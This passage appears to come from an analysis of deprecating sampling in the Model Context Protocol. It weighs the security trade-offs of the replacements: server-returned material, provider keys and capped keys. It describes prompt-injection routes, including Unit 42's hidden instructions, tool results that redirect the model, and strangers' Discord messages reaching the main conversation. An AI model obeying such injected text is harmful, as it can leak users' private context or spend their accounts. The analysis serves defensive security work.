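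| What a hostile server can add to copying the file and returning injected text | Run prompts on the user's account and receive the answers | Send the file to any provider | Run any prompt until the cap, without the host's review | Make the host's model read more text than it needs |

A server that returns material gives the host the most control, especially if the host summarises the material in a fresh context without tools. The host then writes the instruction, and the server never receives the completion. This keeps most of the isolation that sampling could offer without letting the server write the prompt. Having the server use its own key is a better choice for a commercial service whose value lies in its prompts or a specialised model, provided the developer trusts the service with the file. A capped key is mainly an improvement over an unlimited one.

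### Whether deprecation improves security

Van Gent calls the deprecation "net positive" for security because removing sampling reduces the opportunities for prompt injection and data theft. This is correct for attacks that need a callback. Without sampling, the summariser couldn't charge Unit 42's hidden story to the developer's account through the host, or collect a completion that the host had filled with private context.

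The security benefit of deprecating sampling is smaller than it first appears, partly because few hosts supported it, so removing it is unlikely to protect many people. Hosts that already run sampling requests without review can also continue to do so after deprecation, although new hosts are now less likely to add the feature.

Other attacks don't depend on sampling. The instruction that made Unit 42's assistant write like a pirate could have come in an ordinary tool result. Without sampling, outside programs can still question the user or start the agent through elicitation, event subscriptions and messages from a server's interface.

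Some replacements for sampling add new risks, as discord-mcp shows. Its summariser reads messages from strangers, any of whom could include an instruction for the model. With sampling, the host can process those messages in a separate context with no tools, so that only the summary reaches the main conversation. If the server returns the messages instead, all of them may enter that conversation, alongside the developer's other data and tools. The server adds a warning before the messages telling the model to treat them as data, but according to its documentation this isn't "bulletproof".

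The effect on users' safety therefore depends on what server authors do next. Users are safer if a server that misused sampling loses access to their model, but less safe if a server that used sampling properly replaces a prompt the host could inspect with an unlimited key in a settings file. No published study has measured which replacements server authors are choosing. Host makers can get the benefits of the removal before it happens, because a client that doesn't declare support for sampling can refuse every completion request.
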